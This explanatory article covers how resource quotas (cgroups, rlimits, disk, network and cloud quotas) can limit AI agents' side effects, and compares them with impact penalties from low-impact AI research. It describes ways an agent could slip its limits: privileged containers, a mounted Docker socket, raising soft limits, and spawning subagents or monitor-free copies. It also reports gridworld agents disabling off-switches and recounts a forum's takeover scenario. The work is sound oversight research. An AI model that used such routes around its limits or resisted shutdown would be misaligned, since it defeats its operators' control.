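# Resource quotas on storage, compute and network as a way to limit the impact of AI agents

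## What is a hard quota, and how is it enforced?

A resource quota limits how much disk space, memory, processor time or network traffic a program or user may use, or how much money they may spend in a cloud account. Operating systems have offered quotas for decades, mainly to stop one user of a shared machine from crowding out the others. Now that language models can run commands by themselves, quotas may also keep the damage small if a model does something nobody wanted.

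An *agent* here is a language model that acts by itself through tools such as a command line, files, web requests or a cloud account. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, work in a loop that *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model produces a request for a tool, with its arguments. The agent framework, the ordinary software around the model, reads the request and starts a new process to carry it out, such as a compiler or a test suite. The framework collects the output and passes it back to the model for the next round.

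These processes normally run inside a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. (A container is a set of processes that share the host's operating system but have their own view of files and network; a virtual machine has its own operating system.) *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox as a boundary for resource accounting as well as for isolation, and quotas depend on that accounting. The model itself often runs on a provider's servers, and only its commands run in the sandbox. In that case, a processor quota on the sandbox does not limit how much the model can compute.

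A *side effect* is a change the agent makes that its task did not require and its user did not want, such as a deleted folder or a dozen forgotten cloud machines. Quotas can limit side effects because many of the worst things an agent could do take a lot of resources. It can't copy itself to a thousand machines without a lot of computing, or send out a company's whole archive without a lot of traffic. A quota limits that use without relying on the model to behave well. It also doesn't require anyone to specify which changes count as harmful, which is the hard part of designing an impact measure (a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world). But some very harmful acts take very little computing, such as running a short command that deletes a year of work.

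A *hard quota* is a cap that something outside the agent enforces by refusing, slowing or killing whatever would exceed it. A *soft limit* triggers a warning or mild slowing but allows use to continue. A *rate limit* caps use per unit of time.

Quotas also differ in what they count. A cap on memory or disk space applies to the amount in use at one moment, so a program that frees some can use more. A rate limit resets every second or fraction of a second. Only a few limits keep a running total that never resets, and these are the ones that bound what an agent can do over a week.

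### Control groups

Linux does most of this enforcement through *control groups*, or cgroups, a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system) that organizes all processes into a tree of groups and measures what each branch uses. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents the interface, in which each group is a directory and each limit is a file inside it. An administrator writes a number into the file, and the kernel enforces that limit on all processes in the group. Docker, a program for running containers, and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, translate their settings into cgroup limits.

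Memory has two such files, `memory.high` and `memory.max`. When a group's use passes `memory.high`, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. It never kills a process at this threshold, and Heo warns that use can still exceed it under extreme conditions. When use reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory. If it can't bring use down, it starts the out-of-memory killer, which ends a process in the group.

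The kernel can enforce a limit on processor time by slowing a process down, but Zhang and colleagues point out that slowing a process does not recover the memory it already holds. The kernel therefore enforces a hard memory quota by killing the process.

When a group runs out of memory, the kernel kills processes only within that group. By default it selects processes individually, so it may kill only the test suite that used too much memory, and the agent then has to handle a failed command. The `memory.oom.group` setting makes the kernel kill the whole group together, so that no partial workload keeps running. If the agent framework also runs inside the sandbox, as it did in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, this setting kills the framework too.

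Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main control in ordinary use, together with a separate program that monitors the group and either grants it more memory or terminates it. This is sensible for a data centre trying to keep jobs alive. As protection against an agent, `memory.high` is only a soft limit unless the monitoring program is actually in place and terminates the group.

Heo says that memory use may go over even `memory.max` for a short time, and describes the accounting as "not completely water-tight". The kernel counts the programs' own memory, file data that it holds in memory for speed, its internal records of files and directories, and the buffers of network connections. It counts swap, the disk space that serves as overflow for memory, under a separate limit. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, if the host has swap, an operator who caps a container at 300 MB of memory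 and leaves the swap option unset allows it 600 MB of memory and swap together. Setting both options to the same value prevents the container from using swap.

A separate file, `pids.max`, sets the limit on the number of processes. The kernel actually counts threads, the separate strands of execution inside a process, so a program with forty threads counts as forty toward the limit. At the limit, any attempt to create another process fails with the error code `EAGAIN`, but the kernel doesn't kill any existing ones. The classic reason for this cap is the fork bomb, a program that only starts copies of itself. According to Heo, a fork bomb is likely to use up the system's process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. The cap applies only to processes alive at the same time, so an agent with a cap of 256 can still run a million commands one after another.

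For processor time, `cpu.max` holds two numbers, an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. With an allowance of 50,000 and a period of 100,000, the group may run for 50 milliseconds in every 100, which is half of one processor. An allowance of 150,000 gives it one and a half processors. Once the group has spent its allowance its processes wait for the next period. No command fails, everything just takes longer, and a program left running at half a processor still gets twelve processor-hours a day. (Linux also has processor *weights*, which Docker exposes as "CPU shares". These only bite when several groups compete, and a container alone on an idle machine may use all of it. They are soft limits.)

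Limits on disk traffic work in much the same way. `io.max` sets the maximum bytes or operations per second for each disk, with separate figures for reading and writing, and the kernel delays requests over the limit while allowing short bursts. Most programs write into memory, and the kernel copies the data to disk later and must then work out whose data it was. It can do this on ext4, XFS, btrfs and a couple of other file systems. On the rest, Heo writes, the kernel attributes all of these delayed writes to the root of the tree, where no limits apply.

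Two more cgroup files aren't quotas but let an operator stop an agent's sandbox that stays at its limits. `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in a group and in all the groups below it until someone unfreezes them. `cgroup.kill` ends all of those processes, including any copies they make during the kill, so a fork bomb can't escape it.

### Disk space

`io.max` limits how fast data is written to the disk, but not how much is stored there. Linux limits the amount stored through file system quotas. XFS, for example, is a file system common on servers that can apply quotas by user, by group of users, or by *project*. A project is a directory and everything beneath it, which Red Hat's *XFS Quota Management* calls a managed tree, and one quota applies to the whole tree. XFS can limit both the space used and the number of inodes (roughly, the number of files). The inode limit prevents an agent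 from filling the disk's index with millions of empty files.

Each quota has a soft and a hard limit. Red Hat gives the example of a group called "accounting" with a soft limit of 1,000 MB and a hard limit of 1,200 MB. Between the two, the system warns users that they are over the soft limit but leaves them some extra space for their current work, according to Arch Linux's *xfs quota.8*. At the hard limit, further writes fail.

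A project quota is usually the right choice for agents. An agent in a container often runs as root, the all-powerful superuser account, and XFS never enforces user quotas on root. A project quota is based on where a file is stored, regardless of who wrote it, so it still applies.

Docker can set such a cap when it creates a container, with an option that limits the size of the container's file system. With overlay2, one of Docker's storage systems, the option works only if the host's disk uses XFS and the administrator turned on project quotas when mounting it, so it isn't available on ext4. The option covers only the container's own file system. If the operator mounts a host directory into the container so that the agent can work on real files, that directory needs its own quota.

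A cruder workaround is for the operator to make the container's file system read-only and give the agent a single writable folder, held in memory, with a fixed size. Anything the agent writes there also counts towards its memory limit.

### Limits on single processes

Unix systems had another set of limits long before control groups, and these still turn up in sandbox configurations, usually through the shell command `ulimit`. They apply to one process at a time. Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes sixteen of them, of which these bear most on agents:

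| Limit | What the kernel counts | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_AS` | Address space of one process | The request for more memory fails |
| `RLIMIT_FSIZE` | Size of any one file the process writes | A signal ends the process; if the process catches the signal, the write fails instead |
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | Processor seconds one process has used in total | A signal that ends the process unless it catches it, repeated every second, then a kill at the hard limit |
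| `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | Files one process has open | Opening another file fails |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | Threads belonging to one user | Creating another process fails |

Limits on a single process give little protection when that process can start others. Each new process inherits the full size of its parent's allowance, not a share of what remains. A script limited to 60 processor-seconds can start a hundred children with 60 processor-seconds each, which together can use 6,000. Similarly, a 1 GB limit on file size allows any number of 1 GB files. Since an agent framework starts a new process for every tool call, an agent's total allowance grows with each call it makes in its normal work.

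Unlike the other limits in the table, `RLIMIT_NPROC` counts all of a user's processes, including those in other containers. In Docker's example, four containers run as the same user with a process limit of three. The first three start, but the fourth fails because the others have used up the user's allowance. Agents that share a user account could block one another in the same way. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit on an agent running as root.

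One of the old limits, `RLIMIT_RSS`, has no effect on current Linux kernels. It is meant to cap the physical memory a process occupies, and Docker still lists it among the options for a container. According to Linux man-pages, it has an effect only in releases of Linux 2.4 before 2.4.30, a kernel version from the early 2000s.

The terms are also misleading, because in this older system the kernel enforces the "soft limit", while the "hard limit" is the maximum to which a process may raise its own soft limit. GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* adds that only the superuser can raise the hard limit. An agent with a command line can therefore raise its own soft limits with a single command. For safety purposes, only the hard limit counts as a hard quota, and only if the agent runs without root privileges.

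### Network traffic and cloud accounts

The control groups that limit processor, memory, disk traffic and process count don't limit network traffic, so the operator has to do that another way, typically on the host's side of the container's network connection. Only the traffic that leaves the sandbox, called *egress*, can affect anyone else.

A network rate limit delays or drops packets once traffic exceeds a set speed, which only slows transfers. With a total-byte quota, a counter starts at, say, 1 GB and goes down with each packet, and the firewall drops all further packets once it reaches zero. Linux supports both, but a container doesn't get either automatically. Docker's `run` command has options to limit how fast a container reads from and writes to a disk, but none to limit how fast or how much it sends over a network.

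Cloud providers set *service quotas*, which limit how many machines or processors an account can have and how many requests it can make. The provider checks the quota at each new request. If an account has a quota of 64 processors and an agent has already started machines with 60, a request for a machine with eight more fails. The existing machines keep running and the provider doesn't check them again, so they can run for a year without exceeding the quota. A service quota therefore limits how much an agent can have at once, but limiting the bill requires a spending cap, which has its own delays.

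The quota here applies to the account, which several agents may share. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, all agents in an account draw on the same capacity. According to AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, when any one agent exceeds the quota, the provider throttles all of them. The document recommends running important agents on separate instances with their own resources and tracking how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each agent consumes. This guidance is meant to keep systems reliable and customer-facing agents quick, but such quotas also matter for limiting impact, because for an agent whose model runs in the cloud, a quota on tokens or requests is one of the few limits on the model's own computing.

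### One budget for an agent and everything it starts

Control groups limit the total resources that a group of processes can use, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by starting more processes, as it can under per-process limits. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any child it starts begins in the same group and shares the same allowance. A compiler that the agent starts, the helpers that the compiler starts, and a background job that the agent has forgotten about all count towards one total.

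Groups can also contain groups. A limit on the outer group applies to everything inside it, whatever limits the inner groups have. Heo writes that "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent". The inner limits may add up to more than the outer one. For example, an agent with a 4 GB limit might start three *sub-agents*, copies of itself that each handle part of the task, and each might have its own inner group with a 2 GB cap. Those caps total 6 GB, but if all three sub-agents grow at once, the kernel starts killing processes when their combined use reaches 4 GB, although none has reached its own cap.

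An agent with ordinary permissions can't move one of its processes out of its own branch of the tree. To move a process from one group to another, a program needs write access to the nearest group that contains both. For any destination outside the agent's branch, that group is above the part of the tree the agent can write to, so the kernel rejects the move. The files that set the agent's limits also belong to the level above, so the agent can divide its quota as it likes but can't increase it.

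A control group limits only the processes inside its tree, and whether sub-agents are inside depends on how the framework starts them. A sub-agent that runs as a process in the same container shares the container's limit. If the framework gives each sub-agent a new container, each gets its own limit, and ten sub-agents together get ten times as much. An operator who wants a single limit has to use Docker's `--cgroup-parent` option, which places several containers under one common group. A control group can't limit a sub-agent on another machine, so the nearest thing to a common limit there is the service quota on the shared account.

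An operator can also accidentally give an agent a way around its limits. Docker's "privileged" mode, which people use to run Docker inside Docker, makes the control-group files writable from inside the container, so an agent could rewrite its own limits. Mounting Docker's control socket into the container is also risky. According to Docker, a container with that socket and a copy of the Docker program has full access to the host's Docker service. An agent with that access can start a second container with no limits. In both cases, the configuration still shows the original limits, even though the agent can now change or bypass them.

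### What the defaults leave open

None of these limits exists until somebody sets it. In the kernel, the limit files for memory, processes, processor time and disk traffic all start at "max", meaning no limit. Docker follows this default, so a new container may use as much memory and processor time as the host allows. Docker warns that if the host runs out of memory, the kernel starts killing processes to save the system, and may kill any process, including Docker. To reduce that risk, Docker makes the kernel less likely to kill Docker's own service than the containers.

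Podman, a rival to Docker, makes one exception: its *pids limit* allows each container 2,048 processes by default. That is low enough to stop a fork bomb before it takes down the host, and far more than most agents need.

Researchers also keep the default of no resource limits, sometimes for good reason. Zheng and colleagues ran 144 coding tasks in containers this way because they wanted to measure what agents use when unconstrained.

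A fuller configuration comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, a system in which agents propose experiments, write the code, run it and draft a paper on the results. Each experiment runs in its own Docker container with these settings:

- 8 GB of memory, and 2 GB of shared memory (space that several processes can use together)
- a time limit of 300 to 600 seconds by default
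- an ordinary user account in place of root
- network access on while the system installs software and fetches data, then off before the experiment starts
- automatic removal of the container afterwards

The network rule is the strictest possible quota because it allows no traffic during the experiment. The published list has no cap on processes, disk space or bandwidth, though other measures partly substitute for some of these. The system scans the generated code before running it and blocks the usual Python commands for starting other programs, which makes a fork bomb less likely but not impossible. The time limit also roughly caps everything else. A runaway log growing at 100 MB a second could reach 60 GB in 600 seconds, but then the run ends and Docker deletes the container's files. A host with less than 60 GB free would run out of disk space before then.

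The time limit applies to each run, and the system is built to try again. Liu and colleagues let it refine an idea for up to ten rounds, then change direction and refine for up to ten more. Twenty runs of 600 seconds each come to 200 minutes, not counting the extra runs in which the system repairs failed code. The total grows with the number of runs, just as it grows with the number of processes under a per-process limit.

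Automatic restarts can undo a kill in the same way. Docker doesn't restart containers by default, but many operators turn restarts on to keep services running. Docker then waits 100 milliseconds before the first restart and doubles the wait each time, up to a minute. But if the container runs for ten seconds, the wait drops back to 100 milliseconds. A job that takes fifteen seconds to reach its memory limit could hit that limit thousands of times a day. Only one of Docker's restart policies lets operators set a maximum number of attempts.

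### A worked example

A sandbox might be limited to 4 GB of memory with no swap, 256 processes, 10 GB of disk, and 10 megabits per second of outbound traffic. The operator sets the memory and process limits through control groups, the disk limit through a project quota, and the traffic limit on the host.

Suppose the agent writes a faulty script in which every process starts a copy of itself, and the copies do the same. One process becomes 256 after eight doublings, so if each doubling takes a tenth of a second, the script reaches the limit in less than a second. From then on, every attempt to start another process fails. The host survives, but the existing processes keep running and trying to start more, and the agent can't start a new command to clean them up. Since this sandbox has no processor cap, they can keep every processor on the host busy until somebody kills the group.

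The copies might reach the memory limit before the process cap. A 4 GB limit divided among 256 processes allows about 16 MB each, so if the copies use more than that, the kernel starts killing them before they reach the cap. Under the older per-process limits, 256 processes with 4 GB each could use 1,024 GB in total, more than most servers have.

Next, a program gets stuck in a loop and writes error messages to a log at 100 MB a second. It fills the 10 GB in 100 seconds, and then its writes fail. Other sandboxes on the host are unaffected. Inside this one, every other tool that needs to save a file also fails, even after the faulty program stops, until somebody deletes the log. A limit on disk speed would only have delayed this. At 1 MB a second, the log would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to fill the same space.

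Finally, the network limit of ten megabits per second (1.25 megabytes per second) is slow for a data centre, but it still lets the sandbox send out 108 GB a day. The agent could send out the entire contents of its disk in 8,000 seconds, about two and a quarter hours. To hold the agent to 1 GB a day by speed alone, the operator would have to cut the limit to about 93 kilobits per second, less than a hundredth of what it was, which would make every legitimate upload very slow. A total-byte quota of 1 GB a day would let those uploads run at full speed and would stop a leak after 800 seconds.

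## Does capping resources limit impact in the sense researchers mean?

The sandbox in that example limits what an agent uses. Researchers working on *low-impact AI* try to limit how much an agent changes the world, so that it does its task and leaves everything else roughly as it was. A cap on resources achieves this only if causing harm would take more resources than doing the task. In the standard example from this research, a vase stands on the shortest path across a room, so an agent uses fewer resources by knocking it over than by going around it.

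### Three formulas for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the trouble that a simple goal can cause in a very powerful AI. An AI with the goal of filtering spam from one account might shut down the whole internet. Designers could try to list everything it mustn't do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world. The AI maximizes

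U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters. They put an upper bound on u, at a level that is not too hard to come close to, and no bound on R. The AI then can't make up for a huge impact by doing the task a little better.

To measure impact, one needs something to compare the result with, called the *baseline*. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a real probability, they suppose that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the signal failing. They describe each possible world w by a long list of readings, V_w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. For a very capable AI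 they want millions or billions of these. One of their formulas for impact is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

P(V_w | X) is the probability of that exact list of readings if the AI is on, and P(V_w | ¬X) is the probability if it is off. The outer bars take the absolute value of the difference, and max_w picks the largest difference over all possible worlds. In a toy version with only a few possible lists, one might have a probability of 0.30 with the AI off and 0.31 with it on. If no other list's probability changes by more, R is 0.01. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure anything on Io.

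Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent puts out of reach. Their agents move around gridworlds, small grids in which a program takes one step at a time, and a *state* is a complete description of the grid at one moment. *Relative reachability* is

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ_x max(reach(b; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

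Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, N is the number of possible states, and Σ_x adds up over every possible state x. The term reach(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise shrinks by a fixed factor for each step needed. If that factor is 1, distance doesn't matter and reach is the chance of ever arriving. Taking the larger of the difference and 0 counts losses and ignores gains, so d is the average loss of reachability across all states. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where β is again a weight.

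Relative reachability averages over states, so its penalty is higher for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, which rules out fewer states. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act and so penalizes both equally.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. They serve as a yardstick for how much an action changes what the agent could achieve:

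Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals i. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best on that goal, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. To make the units comparable, Turner and colleagues divide by Scale(s), the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), and the agent maximizes

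R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward and λ is the weight. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change these values to 10, 0 and 12. The penalty is 0 + 10 + 2 = 12 and the scale is 30, so with λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27 points of reward.

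The third goal adds to the penalty even though its value went up. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses so that the agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown improves its prospects on almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that.

Experiments tested the idea in five gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The agent with the full penalty passed all five tests, even though its auxiliary goals were random, and in further runs as few as five random goals were enough. But the worlds were tiny, episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the successful agent had a perfect model of its surroundings. A version without a model still disabled the off-switch.

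### The trouble with baselines

Measuring impact against the obvious baseline, the state in which the agent started, gives the agent a reason to stop anything from changing. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a hungry customer. No one could restore the starting state once the customer ate the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates another problem, called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for saving it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

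Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the agent is penalized only once for each change. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will later break, gets no penalty at that step because the vase is still whole. To catch the delayed damage, the agent has to simulate what will happen after the action and after doing nothing.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds cases where this step-by-step version also fails. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing for a moment may cause a crash, so inaction is a poor standard of safety. Some offsetting is also good. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. Under this baseline, however, the agent was already penalized for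 the damage when it opened the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

The usual reference point is still some form of inaction, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) say that any such method also needs a measure that reflects the changes people care about and a *world model*, which the agent uses to predict what its actions will do. They think the world model has had too little attention. Because the agent computes its impact from its own predictions, it can lower its penalty by changing those predictions.

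### A quota as a constraint

A set of quotas fits into the same notation. The agent should

maximize the expected value of Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)

subject to Σ_t c_k(s_t, a_t) ≤ B_k for every resource k, on every run

where r is the task reward at step t, c_k is the amount of resource k that the step uses, and B_k is the quota for that resource. The words "on every run" matter, because a limit on the average would be much weaker. An average of 100 processor-hours allows one run in ten to use 1,000 if the other nine use none.

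Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write nearly the same condition for language-model agents, with example budgets of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and five dollars. The run ends when any one budget runs out. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to watch their own budgets, but concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

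A quota requires far less than an impact measure does. The meter starts at zero, so the designer doesn't have to define a hypothetical world to compare against. The kernel counts the bytes a program has written, and nobody has to predict their effects. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much harm a given amount of reward justifies, which would be another chance for error. The strange incentives mostly disappear too, because taking away the customer's sushi or putting the vase back on the belt adds to a count of moves. And since the meter is outside the agent, changing the agent's predictions doesn't change the reading.

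The drawback of this simplicity is that a quota measures the resources an agent uses rather than the changes it causes. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare a world where the AI is on with one where it is off, using billions of readings such as the air pressure in Dhaka. They leave out the AI's own electricity consumption because it differs between the two worlds merely because the AI is on. A resource quota counts that electricity, or something close to it, but none of the effects on the wider world that their readings are meant to detect.

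Capping a quantity and penalizing an agent for using it are closely related mathematically, so the choice between them matters less than which quantity is limited and whether the agent or something outside it does the counting. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) handles a token budget by maximizing J − λ(C − B), where J is the task reward, C is the total number of tokens used, B is the budget and λ is the penalty per token. If the best plan leaves some of the budget unused, λ is zero, so a loose cap doesn't change the agent's behavior. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight on an impact penalty likewise plays the role of λ for an implied cap on impact. A designer could therefore cap impact or penalize computing.

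### The vase on the shortest path

In the example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path and breaks if the agent walks into it, but going around takes a little longer.

Take a grid two squares high and five wide. The agent starts at the left end of the top row and has to reach the right end. The vase is on the middle square of that row. The direct route takes four moves and breaks the vase on the second. The detour through the bottom row takes six. A quota on moves then has these effects:

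| Cap on moves | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Stops before the vase | Stops short of B |
| 2 or 3 | Breaks the vase, stops short of B | Stops short of B |
| 4 or 5 | Breaks the vase, reaches B | Stops short of B |
| 6 or more | Breaks the vase, reaches B | Reaches B |

A cap can't rule out the direct route without also ruling out the detour. With a cap of 3, the task fails, and an agent that doesn't know about the cap may break the vase as well. With a cap of 4 or 5, the agent can complete the task only by the direct route, which breaks the vase. With a cap of 6 or more, both routes are open, and the agent takes the direct one because it is quicker.

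Starting with a very low cap and raising it until the agent succeeds, as a cautious operator might, is the worst approach here. The agent first reaches B at a cap of 4, where the only way to succeed is to break the vase.

A relative reachability penalty easily protects the vase on the same grid. Before the vase breaks, the agent can reach 19 states: nine with the vase whole (the agent can be on any other square) and ten with it broken. Afterwards it can reach only the ten with the vase broken. If the penalty ignores how many moves it takes to reach a state, breaking the vase is penalized 9/19, or about 0.47, and the detour zero. Suppose that reaching B earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. Before the penalty, the direct route is worth 0.96 and the detour 0.94, so the agent takes the detour if the penalty's weight β is above about 0.042.

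In this grid the safe range for the weight is very wide, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be in general. They don't think it is especially safe to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing for a million small reductions, and the next one might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically instead.

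Krakovna and colleagues also object to constraints, using the example of making an omelette. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs, however much someone wanted the omelette. A penalty is more flexible because a large reward can outweigh it. This objection applies to constraints on effects. A quota on moves or electricity limits only the resources the agent uses, so it allows the omelette as well as the broken vase.

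### The separation condition

Write c_H for what the harmful plan costs and c_S for what the safe plan costs. A quota B permits the safe plan if c_S ≤ B, and blocks the harmful one if B < c_H. To do both, it has to satisfy

c_S ≤ B < c_H

This is the *separation condition*. Such a B exists only if the safe plan uses fewer resources than the harmful one. In the grid, c_S is 6 and c_H is 4, so no such B exists.

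The condition is easier to meet with quotas on several resources. Each quota must allow what the safe plan uses, but together they can still block the harmful plan if it uses more of at least one resource. For example, an agent that secretly sends out a database may need less processor time than one that analyses it, but it sends far more data, so a network quota can block it. If the harmful plan needs no more of any resource than the safe plan does, no quota on these resources can block it without also blocking the safe plan.

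A harmful plan's resource use should be counted only up to the point where the damage happens. The direct route takes four moves, but the vase is gone after two. Likewise, if an agent sets out to delete a thousand files and each deletion uses one unit of some resource, a quota of 100 stops it after a hundred files. Here the quota limits the size of the damage, but that doesn't help if the first file was the important one.

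In a changed version of the grid, the harmful plan takes more moves. The direct route is clear, and the vase is in the bottom right corner. The designer has carelessly rewarded the agent for collecting a coin on the same square as the vase. The agent would now take a longer route of six moves and break the vase on the fifth. A cap of four moves allows the direct route but stops the agent before it reaches the vase on the longer one, even if no one has written a rule about vases or knows that one is there.

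Many of the cases that worry researchers resemble this second grid. Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known example is an AI that takes control of the Earth's resources to make paperclips, which requires vastly more of every resource than making a few boxes of them. A smaller example is an agent that needs one cloud machine for two hours but starts 500 machines for an hour instead. The safe plan uses 2 machine-hours and the harmful one uses 500, so any cap from 2 to 499 allows the first and rules out the second. The operator could guess 20 or 200, and either would work. When the two plans use similar amounts, the operator has to know both amounts quite exactly before the agent starts.

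Impact measures can fail in the same way as the vase quota if they count the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others toxic waste. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by weight, the AI has a reason to choose it. Suppose the toxic reaction makes one tonne of poison where the harmless one makes ten tonnes of oxygen. A cap of five tonnes would then allow only the toxic reaction. Lindner and colleagues conclude that, whatever the weight on this penalty, the plant either stands idle or may release toxic waste.

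### Charging for resources: the street lamp

An older proposal would build resource limits into the goal itself. It comes from an online discussion of whether an AI with a narrow goal could still be dangerous. One participant imagined a system that has to keep a street corner at a constant level of light, and might therefore come to treat the sun as an obstacle. Another predicted that the system would wipe out humanity, because people might one day decommission the lamp or waste energy it could use for lighting.

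An engineer in the discussion replied with a more careful goal:

F(light at the detector) − G(resources used)

F, the reward for brightness, is flat across a broad band of acceptable brightness and falls off smoothly on either side, so the system gains nothing extra by keeping the light perfectly constant. F counts only the next five years, after which people would review the system. G, the penalty for using resources, is *convex*, meaning that each further unit of resources adds a larger penalty than the one before. The system would still resist being switched off early and might still consider the risk from asteroids. But analyzing that risk also uses resources, so it would stop once it expected no countermeasure to be worth the penalty. It would even reject a plan that was certain to work if the penalty for the resources used exceeded the value of the extra light.

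A convex penalty works as a cap. Suppose F can never exceed 100 and G is the square of the number of units used. The second unit adds 3 points to the penalty and the tenth adds 19. At ten units the total penalty is 100, the most the system could gain, so it gains nothing overall by using more. A hard quota is the extreme version, with a penalty of zero up to the limit and an infinite penalty beyond it.

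Below that limit the two differ, because the penalty also gives the system a reason to use fewer resources. This helps if the danger is waste, but it does harm if acting carefully takes more resources. In the first grid, if the penalty is the square of the number of moves, it is 16 for the direct route and 36 for the detour, so the agent has more reason to break the vase than it had before.

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in language models driving tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it or use extra fuel to swerve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 extra unit of fuel, and 38.7% when it took 8. Not every model responded to the amount of fuel required, but none had much reason to save it, since no tractor ran out. No fuel quota could protect the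 animals, because driving over them never uses more fuel than swerving.

Others in the street-lamp discussion objected that nobody had defined "resources", and that a system could escape the limit by pricing them wrongly or tampering with the prices. One participant described how an AI could make itself smarter, earn money on the stock market and buy a generator, so that its own thinking no longer costs anything, then take over the world to protect the generator. Alternatively, if the monitor is inside the AI, the AI could build a copy of itself without the monitor.

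The engineer replied that "resources used" meant everything the system directs towards its goal, not just the power it draws from the grid. Money from the stock market would count as soon as the system spent it. The engineer admitted that defining this for a machine is hard, but argued that an AI that can plan such a takeover must already understand cause and effect, and so must be able to work out what it is using. The critic found this plausible, provided the count included the resources used by a copy that didn't care about resources and hid its activities from the original.

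The reply shows that a capable AI could work out the right figure, but not that the figure in its goal is the right one. Designers have to specify that figure before the AI understands anything. A hard quota avoids this difficulty because it counts everything that passes through the meter, whatever its purpose, and doesn't rely on the agent to assign values. But because it counts only what passes through the meter, it misses the generator and anything else the agent acquires outside it.

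Copies are a problem for impact measures as well. Naiff and Goel report an argument that an agent can avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a *subagent*, a separate system that gains the power in its place. This works because the penalty is calculated only from what the original agent can do. Quotas do somewhat better, as long as the copies stay in the agent's control group and share its limits. Ye and Tan extend this to agents that delegate work by requiring that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. Neither rule limits a copy on a computer that the operator doesn't control.

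Armstrong and Levinstein note that many AIs, each with a low impact, might have a large impact together. For example, a thousand agents with a quota of $10 each can spend $10,000 in total without any one agent's spending looking unusual.

### Resources used and resources held

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent both for using up resources and for gaining them, which no single quota does. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay that sets out the idea at length, distinguishes two kinds of impact. An agent can spend a lot on its goal, which leaves less for every other goal, or it can gather money, computing power or skills, which lets it do more of almost everything. The formula covers both because it counts any change in what the agent could achieve, up or down.

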